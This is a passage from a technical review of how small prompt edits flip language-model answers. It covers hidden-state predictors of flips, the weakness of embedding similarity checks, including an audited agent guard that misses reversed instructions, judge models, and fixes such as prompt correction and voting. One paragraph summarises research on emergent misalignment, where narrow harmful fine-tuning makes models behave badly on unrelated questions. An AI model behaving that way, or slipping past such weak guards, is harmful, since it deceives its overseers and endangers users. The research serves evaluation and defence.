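The strongest evidence for the proposal comes from *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), which tested Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B on 500 MMLU questions, each with six rewrites. For the questions each model answered correctly in the original version, about 8% of the rewrites made Qwen3 answer incorrectly, and 7% did so for Gemma.

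The first method tested was a linear estimate like the margin condition in the previous section, using hidden states from halfway through Qwen3. It reached an AUC of 0.68, worse than the 0.87 from the original margin alone, which doesn't use the rewrite. The estimate also almost never predicted that the right answer would lose its lead, although 193 rewrites caused errors.

A simpler model worked better. It uses three numbers: the original margin M, the length of the shift at one layer D_in, and the gain G, which is how much the shift grows by a slightly later layer:

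G = D_out / D_in

A logistic regression combines them into a predicted risk:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁M + β₂D_in + β₃G

Hu and colleagues tested it only on questions and types of rewrite that were absent from its training data.

| Model | AUC of the margin alone | AUC with shift and gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.79 | 0.91 |

These are by far the best results for any internal signal discussed here. But the Qwen3 result uses layers 52 and 54 of 64. By then the model has mostly computed its choice of answer letter, and running the last ten layers would show the answer itself. At layer 48, the AUC was 0.88, hardly better than the margin alone. Hu and colleagues also chose the best layers on the same questions, which slightly inflates the peak result. In Gemma, the useful layers came earlier, at 38 to 45 of 60.

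Part of the AUC also comes from the margin, which measures how fragile a question is and is the same for every rewrite of it. Comparing rewrites of the same question is a fairer test of the shift. Qwen3 had 92 questions with both successful and failed rewrites, which gave 625 pairs of one successful and one failed rewrite. The failed rewrite had the larger shift in 68% of pairs and the larger gain in 78%. The sum of the two identified the failed rewrite in 81% of pairs. The type of rewrite alone identified it in 62%, so the shift alone is only slightly better than knowing which types of edit tend to fail.

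Results were mixed on a second benchmark, ReClor, which tests logical reading. For Qwen3, the margin alone had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.93 for the three-number model. Replacing the gain with D_out raised the three-number model's AUC to 0.98, but Hu and colleagues made that change after seeing the first result, and there were only 15 failures. The original model also predicted that 10% of the rewrites would fail, but only 2.5% did, so anyone using it on new material would have to reset the alarm threshold.

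Nearly all the edits changed more than one word, and some may have changed the meaning. A check by a language model rejected three of the six types of MMLU rewrite for not preserving the task. The AUC stayed at 0.95 when the test was restricted to rewrites that passed, but that test included only 19 failures.

### Same distance, different effect

In a further test, Hu and colleagues separated the effects of distance and direction, which Liu and Chu's copying experiment did not do. They took 72 rewrites that had made Qwen3 fail and moved the hidden state at layer 54 in three ways, always by the same distance.

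| Direction of the change | Average rise in the margin of the right answer | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway back to the original hidden state | 2.15 | 51% |
| Random | 0.01 | 3% |
| Random, at right angles to the way back | −0.005 | 2% |

A movement in one direction repaired half of the failures, but movements of equal length in most other directions had almost no effect. A detector that records only the length of the movement cannot distinguish these cases.

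The same problem affects the gain. As the shift passes through the layers, its later value can be split into a part that points the same way as before and a part r at right angles to it:

δ_later = (1 + q) · δ_earlier + r

By Pythagoras, the gain is then

G² = (1 + q)² + ρ²

where ρ is the length of r divided by the length of the earlier shift. Between layers 52 and 54, failed rewrites had a G² that was 0.44 higher on average than that of successful rewrites of the same question. The ρ² part was 0.38 higher. The shift therefore grew mostly in new directions, not by getting longer in its old one. But if q = 0 and ρ = 1, G² is 2 whether r points toward the right answer or away from it.

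The harmful direction also depends on details of the prompt. In another test, Hu and colleagues gave Qwen3 each question with its options in four orders. Of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure in at least one order, 28 did so in only one, and none did so in all four. A warning that is correct for one order may therefore be a false alarm for another.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast between distance and direction in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on narrow harmful material, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. The researchers measured how far each of 822 questions was from the average of the harmful training data inside the model before that training. Closer questions tended to get more harmful responses from the trained model, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance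 and harmfulness.

They then took eight questions and added random tokens to the end of each, in 200 different ways. This hardly changed the meaning, but the average harmfulness of the responses varied by 50 points or more on a scale of 100. Distance no longer predicted it. A direction that the researchers had fitted to the responses to the 822 questions did:

| Model | Correlation with distance | Correlation with the fitted direction |
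|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | −0.06 | +0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.10 | +0.55 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.12 | +0.75 |

A strong negative correlation would have indicated success for distance. Paraphrases gave a similar result, with correlations from −0.23 to +0.07 for distance and from +0.33 to +0.42 for the direction.

This is weaker evidence against embedding shift than it appears, because Li and colleagues measured the distance to the training data, not to the unedited question. They also averaged the hidden states over the response, so the method needs a response from the original model first. They grouped the edits into bins before calculating the correlations, which removes much of the noise and makes the correlations higher than they would be for single edits. The comparison is still fair in that both predictors used the same hidden states, and only the one that kept the direction worked.

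### Large shifts for other reasons

Adding words to a prompt can move a model's hidden states just by making the prompt longer. Few-shot prompts, which include several solved examples before the question, usually help but sometimes make a model less accurate. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) found no clear sign, in the ten models with valid results, that this happens because the examples push the hidden state too far. The correlation between the size of the shift and the change in accuracy was 0.20 and far from significant.

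The few-shot prompts were five to eight times as long as the plain ones. To measure the effect of length, Ovcharov replaced the examples with random text of the same length. According to the summary, length accounts for 40–79% of the shift, but the paper's figures range from 11% to 79% and exceed 40% in only three of 12 models. In Llama 3.3 70B, the random text caused a cosine distance of 0.25, compared with 0.32 for the real examples.

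Subtracting the shift caused by random text reversed the expected relationship. Models whose hidden states moved more because of the examples' content gained more accuracy from them, with a correlation of 0.65. The result is tentative because it covers only ten models, and leaving out one lowers the correlation to 0.50. Still, a large shift may mean that the model is using new information well.

A one-word edit usually changes the length by only a token or two, and nobody has measured how much of the embedding shift this causes. The same kind of control is easy to add here, by comparing the shift after a typo that splits a word into three tokens with the shift after a harmless two-token insertion at the same place.

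Typos can also distort position-by-position comparisons, because a misspelled word that takes up one more token shifts every later word by one position, so the comparison matches different words. Comparing only the last token of each prompt avoids this problem. *How Perturbations Propagate* found that typos changed GPT-2's hidden states more than synonyms or shuffled words did, but attributes part of the difference to this shift. The typo test also edited more words than the synonym test, since typing errors in 5% of the characters would affect nearly a quarter of all five-letter words, while the synonym test replaced 5% of the words. Which edit looks most disruptive also depends on the measure, as the number of dimensions that the hidden states effectively occupy rose most after random token replacements.

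The layer where hidden states shift most may not be the layer that causes the error. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) compared clean and noisy mathematics problems in five models and copied hidden states from the clean run to identify which layers caused the errors. These were not the layers where the hidden states differed most by cosine distance.

Models that read images show the same mismatch between how far their vectors move and whether their answers change. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) altered the images in multiple-choice questions and measured how far Qwen3-VL-2B's vectors moved, as a percentage of the typical distance between the vectors of two unrelated images.

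| Change to the image | Distance moved | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted sideways or vertically | 4% | 6% |
| Padded or cropped | 5% | 7% |
| Rescaled | 5% | 8% |
| Rotated | 9% | 12% |
| Text written over it | 78% | 19% |

Overlaying text on the image moved the vector almost as far as swapping in a different image, yet 81% of the answers stayed the same. A detector with a threshold at, say, half the distance between unrelated images would raise many false alarms and miss most of the flips caused by rotation.

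The table also partly supports the proposal, because the kinds of change that moved the vectors further also flipped more answers. Average shift may reasonably rank kinds of edit even when it cannot identify the individual edit that causes a flip. The text is a special case, though, because it named an answer option and the model may have read it as an instruction. These vectors also come from the model's generated answer, so differences in wording account for part of the movement.

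### Predicting from the text alone

An internal signal is useful only if it beats a prediction from the prompt's text, which takes less compute and works for closed models. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) introduces PromptSET, a dataset for testing such predictions, with 11,469 factual questions and nine rewordings of each. The task is to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral NeMo will answer a given version correctly.

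On questions from TriviaQA, a quiz dataset, the best method for predicting whether a model would answer correctly was a BERT classifier trained on the training questions, which was 66% accurate. The models answered a little under half of the questions correctly, so always predicting a wrong answer would be 52–55% accurate. Asking the models themselves did not help. Llama predicted that it would answer nearly every question correctly, and less than half of its predictions were right.

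Accuracy can mislead when one outcome is rare, as it is on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The best method there had an accuracy of 71%, but the reported precision and recall imply that the models answered only about 11% of the questions correctly. Predicting that every answer was wrong would therefore have been about 89% accurate.

PromptSET does not measure flips directly, because much of the task is recognizing hard questions. Razavi and colleagues also found that rewordings closer to the original were more likely to get a right answer, but some distant rewordings may have changed what was being asked. In one example, "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" became "At which geographical location do the Blue and White Niles meet", and the model replied "Sudan's confluence" instead of Khartoum. That is a poor answer, but the new question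 no longer asks for a city.

### When screening is worth it

AUC does not depend on how common flips are, but the share of correct alarms does. Suppose an evaluator screens 10,000 meaning-preserving edits, of which 2% cause a flip. The detector catches 70% of the flips and raises a false alarm on 30% of the other edits. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUC of 0.77, slightly better than the code probes managed for flaws in handling input. The results are

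flips caught: 200 × 0.70 = 140

false alarms: 9,800 × 0.30 = 2,940

The detector flags 3,080 edits, and only 140 of them, or 4.5%, are real flips. It misses the other 60.

The next table shows how this changes when flips are more frequent or the detector is better. The last row assumes the AUC of 0.95 from Hu and colleagues' Qwen3 test, the same bell curves, and a threshold that gives 10% false alarms.

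| Edits that cause a flip | Flips caught | False alarms | Edits flagged | Flagged edits that are real flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 30% | 3,080 | 4.5% |
| 20% | 70% | 30% | 3,800 | 37% |
| 2% | 86% | 10% | 1,152 | 15% |

A low share of real flips does not make screening useless. Testing 3,080 edits at random would find about 62 flips, so the detector in the first row more than doubles the yield. Finding 140 flips without it would take about 7,000 tests. If screening an edit costs s and testing its response costs t, screening saves money when

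10,000s + 3,080t < 7,000t

or when s is less than 0.39t.

This is easy to achieve for code or long explanations, since a full test may take 20 responses of several hundred tokens each, plus the time to run any programs. For a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer, s and t are nearly equal, so the evaluator should run the test.

The calculation leaves out the work of training the detector. Sternfeld and colleagues trained each code probe on well over a thousand edits to one prompt, which required generating and testing a program for every edit. Such a probe saves nothing unless it also works on new prompts, which they did not test. GPS and the three-number model of Hu and colleagues do work on new texts, but only for classification and multiple choice, where a full test already takes little computation. Screening would save the most if a detector could predict flips in long responses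 to new prompts, but this is still untested.

Screening is better for finding flips than for showing that none exist. Hu and colleagues used their risk score to look for fragile rewrites of 241 new questions without seeing the model's answers. Of the rewrites they selected, 20% caused an error, compared with 2.5% of the low-risk ones. But in the 2% example above, the 6,920 edits that the detector doesn't flag still contain 60 flips, a rate of 0.9%. If even one insecure program would be unacceptable, the evaluator has to test those edits too. To estimate the flip rate, the evaluator must test at least a random sample of the unflagged edits, because testing only the flagged ones would make the model look much less reliable than it is.

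## What similarity scores from text-embedding models miss

Testers use a separate text-embedding model at two points, since it works without access to the hidden states of the model under test. Before running an edited prompt, they check that the edit preserved the prompt's meaning, usually by requiring a cosine similarity above a threshold, such as the 0.8 that Xu and colleagues used in their single-word attack. Afterward, they compare the responses to the original and edited prompts, and if the similarity is high, they conclude that the response did not flip. Both checks work only if texts with the same meaning score higher than texts with different meanings.

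Similarity scores from text-embedding models often miss changes in meaning. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) describe a long sentence about university grants that says additional funding "may be available". Its similarity to the original is 0.96 when the phrase is changed to "may very well be available", and 0.98 when it is changed to "may not be available". Any threshold low enough to accept the harmless edit also accepts the negation.

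The harmless edit adds two words and the negation only one, which may explain the order of their similarity scores. The effect is stronger when the harmless version is a full paraphrase. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and with its negation. Eight of nine models gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie. Jaccard similarity, a measure of word overlap, divides the number of words two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. It is 5/10 for the paraphrase and 7/8 for the negation, which only inserts "not". In a larger test by Cao, eight recent models scored the negation above a good paraphrase in 23% of cases.

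### Five kinds of meaning change

Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, measured how the error rate depends on the kind of change. Their program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, alters one part of the graph and generates a new sentence from it. An embedding model makes an error if it rates the altered sentence at least as similar to the original as a paraphrase. These are the overall rates for 29 models:

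| Change | Illustration | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | "big" becomes "small" | 31% |
| Negation | "need" becomes "don't need" | 29% |
| Swapped roles | The tiger bites the snake, instead of the reverse | 21% |
| Missing detail | The sentence no longer mentions who was bitten | 10% |
| Broader term | "snake" becomes "animal" | 9% |

Two people checked 200 of the altered sentences and found that the meaning had changed in 98–100% of them. The researchers kept only sentences that an automatic check rated as clear contradictions of the original, so the low rate for broader terms does not show that models detect subtle changes well.

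The errors also depend heavily on the paraphrases. One set reuses most of the original words, and 20 of the 29 models scored above 0.9 on it, where 1 is perfect. ChatGPT wrote the other set, which shares far fewer words with the originals, and only one model scored above 0.8 on it. LaBSE, a widely used model, fell from 0.97 to 0.54. Much of the problem, then, is that embedding models give paraphrases low scores for using different words. If the harmless version is also a one-word edit, errors should be less common than in the table.

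### Embeddings compared with judge models

Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, tested 18 ways to score similarity, including language models acting as judges. In their summary, embedding methods gave content that differs in meaning scores of 0.82–0.99, while judges gave such content 0.00–0.29. These ranges come from different tasks and exclude some of the judges' worst results, so the next table compares the methods on the same material. The texts are programming questions, and the altered programs have a swapped operator, such as − for +, or a similar change that makes them fail their tests.

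| Scored by | Synonyms | Negation | Antonyms | Equivalent code | Altered code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.78 |

The judges separated synonyms from opposites much better than the embedding model did. They separated equivalent programs from altered ones less clearly, and Claude 3.5 gave the altered programs an average score of 0.80. The judges still rated equivalent programs higher, whereas the embedding model rated the altered ones higher.

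Nikiema and colleagues also report that replacing cosine similarity with Euclidean distance improves the results for code embeddings by 24–66%. This mostly means that the scores became lower. With the embedding model CodeBERT, altered programs still scored higher (0.76) than equivalent ones (0.69), so no threshold on these averages could separate them correctly. For text embeddings, the change hardly affected the scores. Most text-embedding models produce vectors of length 1, for which

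‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

The distance therefore ranks pairs of texts in exactly the same order as the cosine.

### Word overlap in deep layers

A deeper layer might depend less on the exact words. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested this in June 2026 by treating every layer of several Llama, Gemma and embedding models as a source of text vectors. Each test has an original text a, a paraphrase p and a distractor d, which shares many words with a but means something else. A layer passes if

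distance(a, p) < min(distance(a, d), distance(p, d))

Chance alone would produce a pass about a third of the time. Failures occurred throughout the models' layers, though less often in the later ones. They were most common around the middle, where a probe was also least accurate at recovering the original words from the hidden states. A layer can therefore lose information about exact words without becoming better at representing meaning.

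The two models trained specifically to produce embeddings were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different person or thing, but did much worse when it changed only a colour, a size or who did what to whom. A similarity filter may therefore reject a harmless name change and accept a swap of "greatest" for "smallest".

### An audit of similarity thresholds

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, August 2026) examines software for AI agents that makes decisions by comparing a cosine similarity with a fixed threshold. One company's guard checks whether a rewritten instruction has kept its meaning, and raises an alarm if the similarity falls below 0.60. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building such software, includes a component that accepts an answer as correct if its similarity to the reference answer is at least 0.8. A filter in another toolkit, LangChain, discards documents as redundant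 using a threshold of 0.95.

Frias first compared reversed instructions with faithful restatements, using 20 original texts and nine configurations of seven embedding models. In all 180 comparisons, the reversal moved the vector less than the restatement did, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. But the reversals changed only a word or two and had an average word overlap of 0.72 with the original, while the restatements had an overlap of 0.06. A program that only counted shared words would have given the same result, so the comparison does not prove that embeddings cannot represent negation.

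The second comparison held word overlap roughly constant. For each original text, Frias used two variants with high overlap, one that kept the meaning and one that reversed it, and a matching two with low overlap. This gave 80 pairs of texts across two tasks. Reversals now moved the vector more than faithful versions did in 29 of the 36 combinations of configuration, task and overlap level. These results share texts and some models, so they are weaker evidence than 36 independent trials, but they contradict the claim that embeddings contain no information about negation.

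*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) supports this with evidence from models that match images to text. Adding "not" moved the text vector in a fairly consistent direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 between the movements for different concepts. Comparing two texts by cosine similarity ignores this direction, much as measuring only the length of a shift in hidden states ignores the direction of that shift.

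#### Why a fixed threshold is still unsafe

Invented scores show how both of Frias's results can be true:

| | Same meaning | Opposite meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Most words shared | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Few words shared | 0.70 | 0.65 |

In each row, the text with the same meaning scores higher. But no single threshold classifies all four cases correctly, because a typical reversal (0.90) scores higher than a typical restatement (0.70). A threshold of 0.92 would reject the restatement, and one of 0.68 would accept the reversal.

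Frias found that the best thresholds for high and low overlap differed by a median of 0.26. Frias then applied five thresholds from existing software and vendor advice to every configuration and task. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on matching pairs and accuracy on reversed pairs, ranged from 45% to 70%, with a median of 52.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The company's guard missed all 56 changes of meaning in two test sets. One change replaced "withhold" with "administer" in an instruction about giving a study drug to participants with chest tightness, and had a similarity score of 0.96. The lowest score among the 56 was 0.83, far above the alarm threshold. Raising the threshold would not have helped much, because faithful rewrites scored about the same (0.87–0.99). Even when Frias chose the threshold on the test data, balanced accuracy stayed below 58%.

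Similarity scores were worse at detecting changes from "must" to "should" than at detecting negation. The AUC for negation was about 0.44, close to guessing (0.5), but the AUC for "must" to "should" was 0.00 in one test set and 0.13 in the other. In the first set, every weakened instruction scored as more similar to the original than every faithful rewrite did. The scores were nearly as bad at detecting changed quantities.

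The audit has only ten pairs for each combination of task, meaning and overlap, and one annotator labelled them. A language model generated the texts, mostly short instructions about software and medicine, and Frias tested only one complete system in use. The figures may not apply to other material.

One-word edits avoid some of the problem because most words stay the same. With high overlap, the two strongest models in the audit separated reversals from paraphrases with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90. But the configuration in the company's guard did no better than chance overall, so results depend heavily on the embedding model. Overlap also depends on the length of the prompt. Replacing one word leaves an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67, in a question of five distinct words, and 49/51, or 0.96, in a prompt of 50. A threshold that works for short questions would probably accept almost any one-word edit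 to a long prompt.

A tester who wants to use a similarity threshold should try it on harmless and harmful edits of the same size. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares such edits by inserting a harmless term into one copy of a sentence and a negation into another. Some embedding models separated the two kinds of edit and others could not, and some models' scores depended strongly on the new word's position in the sentence.

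### Measuring drift between responses

Embeddings are also a convenient way to measure how much free-form responses change. Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025), in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, gave nine models reworded prompts for ten tasks, such as medical guidance and policy explanations. For responses yᵢ and yⱼ with embeddings s(yᵢ) and s(yⱼ), they define drift as

D = 1 − cos(s(yᵢ), s(yⱼ))

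Average drift was 0.42 for GPT-3.5 and 0.64 for GPT-2 Large. The models ranked similarly under three embedding models, although the detailed patterns differed. The method can show that one model's responses vary more than another's in wording, tone or content, and it needs no correct answers and works for closed models.

A drift score based on embedding similarity cannot show whether the answer flipped. Two medical explanations that differ only in whether they call a dose safe could have very low drift, while two correct explanations in different styles could have high drift. Some drift may also be appropriate, since several rewordings changed the prompt's tone or added a scenario. The researchers also used an embedding threshold, along with rules and manual review, to check that the reworded prompts kept the same meaning, so an embedding error in that check could carry over into the drift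 scores.

The drift score also includes random variation between runs. One way to correct for this is to run each version several times and calculate

excess drift = B − (W₀ + W₁)/2

B is the average distance between responses to the original and edited prompts, W₀ is the average distance between different responses to the original, and W₁ is the same for the edited prompt. The excess is B minus the average of W₀ and W₁. If B is 0.42, W₀ is 0.40 and W₁ is 0.38, the excess is only 0.03. The permutation test of Rauba and colleagues can check whether the excess could be due to chance. Even a large, statistically significant excess could come from a change in style.

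### Training embeddings to notice negation

Cosine similarity adds up a contribution from each entry of the two vectors, and some entries are more useful than others for recognizing negation. Cao's remedy gives these entries more weight without retraining the model. For each entry k, Cao calculates v̄ₖ, its average contribution to the similarity between a text and its paraphrase minus its contribution to the similarity between the text and its negation. After scaling these values so that the largest is 1, the weight is

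wₖ = exp(a·v̄ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(a·v̄ⱼ)

With a = 2, the most useful entry gets e², or 7.4, times the weight of one that makes no difference.

This raised the share of cases in which eight models preferred the paraphrase to the negation from 77% to 82%, but lowered correlation with human similarity ratings by about one point on a scale of 100. On a harder test that combined negations with antonyms and offered three choices, weights from 200 examples of the same kind raised accuracy from 59% to 74%, while weights from simple negations raised it by only about 2 points. The method therefore needs examples of the changes it is supposed to catch, and it still leaves many errors.

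Another approach is to retrain the embedding model. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) does this with examples of negation and hedging, which could help with changes such as "must" to "should". But retraining can damage other abilities. In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026), Ralev, Baral and colleagues added examples with negations, swapped roles and changed spatial relations to the training data of four models. Search performance fell by 8–9% for three of them and by 40% for the fourth, while the models became only partly better at recognizing changed meanings.

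A tester who keeps a separate model for checking edits can accept worse search results, but that model may improve only on the kind of pair in its training data. Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, trained three embedding models on pairs that use nearly the same words, often in a different order. The models reached an AUC of 0.87–0.93 on new pairs of this kind, but their AUC on recognizing duplicate questions fell from 0.81–0.83 before the training to 0.69–0.74 after it.

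### Reading both texts together

An embedding model processes each text separately, so the information in each vector is fixed before the comparison. A model that reads both texts together can compare "withhold" with "administer" directly. Deng tested both approaches on sentence pairs with matched word overlap. Ordinary embedding models had an AUC of 0.55–0.70, while probes on language models that read both sentences reached 0.90–0.96. When Deng replaced the second sentence with an unrelated one, the probes fell to chance, so they were using the relation between the two sentences. Most of the changed sentences had their words rearranged, which is probably harder to detect with an embedding model than a replaced word.

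Reading the texts together is not enough. Deng found that rerankers, which read a query and a document together to sort search results, had AUCs on the same task ranging from 0.55 to 0.94, with BGE-reranker-large the highest. Some of the others presumably measure a document's relevance to a query, and a sentence is usually relevant to its own negation.

Entailment models also read both texts, and predict whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Two texts with the same meaning should imply each other, so a tester should run the model in both directions. Such models are small, and Li, Michail and colleagues used one to filter their altered sentences. But the one Frias tried had an AUC of 0.83 on one set of instructions and only 0.53 on a set from a separate writing session. The second set had only 40 pairs, so the true value could lie between 0.36 and 0.71. The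 balanced accuracy of a correction for word overlap fell similarly, from 75% to 53%. Testers should therefore try any such check on texts from someone who did not help to build it.

A general language model can act as a judge without special training, but not every model is good at it. Deng asked several models directly whether two sentences meant the same thing. Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.92–0.99, while Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B had about 0.61, although probes on their hidden states reached about 0.90. The prompt also matters. In Nikiema and colleagues' tests, giving GPT-4o six scored examples of each kind of pair raised its average rating for synonyms from 0.79 to 0.85 and lowered its ratings for the two kinds of opposite-meaning pairs from about 0.3 to 0.13 and 0.28. Judges can also disagree about harmless edits, as Klein's two judges did.

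The main argument for embeddings is that they need less computation, but that matters mostly in search. A search engine can compute a million vectors once and reuse them, while a judge would read a million pairs for every query. A tester with 600 edits to one prompt has only 600 pairs to check. Sampling several responses per prompt can add more, since comparing each of 20 responses to one prompt with each of 20 responses to another makes 400 pairs. Grading each response once against a reference answer reduces this to 40 evaluations.

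### Which check to use

The choice between embeddings and a judge depends on what counts as a flip. If a program can compare the answers directly, neither is needed.

| What the tester compares | Main check | Use of embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Option letters, labels or numbers | Extract the answers and compare them by rule | None |
| Programs | Run both on the same tests, including tests for the property at risk | None |
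| Refusals | A judge sorts each response into a category | None |
| Short factual answers | A judge compares each answer with a reference | None |
| Long explanations or advice | A judge compares the conclusions and important details | Choosing which pairs to read first |
| Tone or style | Excess drift, with people reading a sample | Main measurement |
| Original and edited prompts | A judge reads both, and people check disputed edits | Finding edits that changed the topic |

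When two long explanations have a very low similarity score, the pair is worth reading because one response is often about something else. Several embedding models in Nikiema and colleagues' study gave unrelated texts average scores of only 0.03 to 0.17. A high score doesn't justify skipping a pair, since "withhold" and "administer" scored 0.96.

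## Reducing flips once they have been found

Rewording one fragile prompt fixes only that prompt, and other users will make different typos. The more general remedies available depend on what the tester controls. Anyone can change the input text, but retraining requires access to the model's weights. For most of these remedies, researchers have measured only how often harmless edits flip the response, not how often the response stays the same when an edit should change it.

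### Correcting the prompt first

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to repair the text before it does the task. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large, two fairly old models. For three classification tasks, they used DeepWordBug and TextFooler to find the misspellings and word swaps that hurt performance most when made in the instruction. They then gave the model three examples of damaged instructions with their repairs and asked it to repair the new one without changing the answer labels.

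The table compares this with other methods. The falls are relative, not in percentage points.

| Method | Fall after word swaps | Fall after misspellings | Accuracy with clean instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | 7.7% | 80.1% |
| One correction | 13.0% | 1.6% | 80.0% |
| Up to five corrections in a row | 12.5% | 1.5% | 80.0% |
| Vote over five corrected versions | 13.0% | 3.7% | 80.0% |
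| Substituting more predictable words | 18.2% | 11.0% | 79.3% |
| Training the model to correct instructions | 7.2% | 3.0% | 79.1% |
| Training hidden states to match | 11.3% | 5.3% | 79.8% |

One correction removed about four fifths of the damage from misspellings but only a quarter of that from word swaps. A misspelling usually still shows which word the writer meant, while a wrong but correctly spelled word may not. Repeating the correction hardly helped.

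The last two methods require access to the model's weights. Training the model to correct instructions gave the best average result, but the 2,882 training pairs included edits made by TextFooler and DeepWordBug, the two attacks used in the test. This method may do worse on other kinds of edit.

Correction takes one to five extra calls to the model. If thousands of texts share one instruction, the tester makes these calls only once, whereas voting takes five times as many calls for every classification.

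Agrawal and colleagues did not test edits that should change the response. A corrector could easily undo such an edit, for example by turning "phonemes" back into "characters" or "20% of $50" into "20% off $50". Showing users the corrected text and adding numbers and negations to the list of protected words would both help.

### Voting over several wordings

Another option is to ask the question in several wordings and take the most common answer. Suppose a yes-or-no question has five wordings, each gets the right answer 80% of the time, and the errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of the five are right:

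10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 ≈ 0.94

The 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose which three or four wordings are right.

Real errors are correlated, because some questions are hard in any wording. Suppose the model always gets 50% of the questions right, always gets 10% wrong, and gets the remaining 40% right in 75% of the wordings. Its average accuracy is still 80%. But voting helps only with the last group, where it raises accuracy from 75% to 90%, so overall accuracy rises only to 86%.

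Voting lowers accuracy when the model is usually wrong. If the model answers each wording correctly 40% of the time, a majority vote over five wordings is correct only 32% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to missed changes, so a model that overlooks "minimum" in 60% of wordings would overlook it in 68% of votes.

Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, describes the loss from correlation with a standard formula. If N votes have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

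N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Eight votes with a correlation of 0.3 are worth only 2.6. (The formula describes how much the share of right votes varies, so it is only a rough guide to the majority's accuracy.)

Varying the prompts did not help gpt-oss-120b on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, although it should lower the correlation between attempts. Eight attempts with the same prompt solved 39.3 problems on average, and mixtures of four different strategies solved 38 to 40. Nitarach concludes that more variety makes results worse, but each mixture ran only once and the ordinary runs had a standard deviation of 1.7, so the differences could be noise. Nitarach also reports a negative correlation between attempts on every problem measured, but this is an artefact of the formula, which gives exactly −1/(N − 1) for N attempts at any problem when some are right and some are wrong.

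Voting has worked better for labelling text. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) had GPT-4o mini sort 500 questions by the type of answer they ask for, using 20 wordings of the instruction at temperature 0. Accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% depending on the wording. Two single wordings gave the same label 71% of the time on average. Two votes over five wordings each agreed nearly 90% of the time, and two votes over ten agreed 95% of the time, though a vote over ten takes ten times as many model calls as a single wording. Part of the rise in agreement may come from overlap, since two random groups of ten out of 20 wordings share five on average. Average accuracy also rose by about 9%. Liu warns that voting can entrench a wrong answer, but did not test edits that change the meaning.

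Shared errors can cancel the benefit of voting, even among different models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. One model's answers to five wordings of a question could share even more errors. Voting over repeated runs improved 18 of 20 models in *SafeLawBench* (2025), all with an average accuracy above 49%. But in *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), which tests whether models can check mathematical reasoning step by step, voting lowered one of GPT-OSS 20B's scores on altered items from 76% to 32%.

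The wordings also need to be independent of the user's mistake. If a program generates them from a prompt with "20% of" where the user meant "20% off", all five will have the wrong meaning.

Step-by-step reasoning also needs no access to weights, but it does not reliably reduce flips. It made gpt-4.1 more stable in *The Illusion of Robustness*. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), where models rated recorded actions against reworded instructions, reasoning made GPT-5.1 more stable but Claude Sonnet 4.6 less stable. Combining the ratings from several paraphrases reduced instability and error in all five models tested.

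### Training on the majority answer

With access to the weights, one can intervene during a run, for example by suppressing an inert word, or make lasting changes to the model. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) train a model to give its own majority answer under every wording, which removes the need for a vote each time. The method needs no correct labels, because it treats an answer as correct if more than half of an item's wordings lead to it. If no answer has a majority, training skips the item.

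The main part of the training objective raises the probability of c under every wording by minimizing

L₁ = −(1/V) Σᵥ log P(c | wording v)

A second part takes the wordings that lead to c most confidently and averages their token probabilities into a target q̄. It then pulls the probabilities q_s of the remaining wordings S towards that target:

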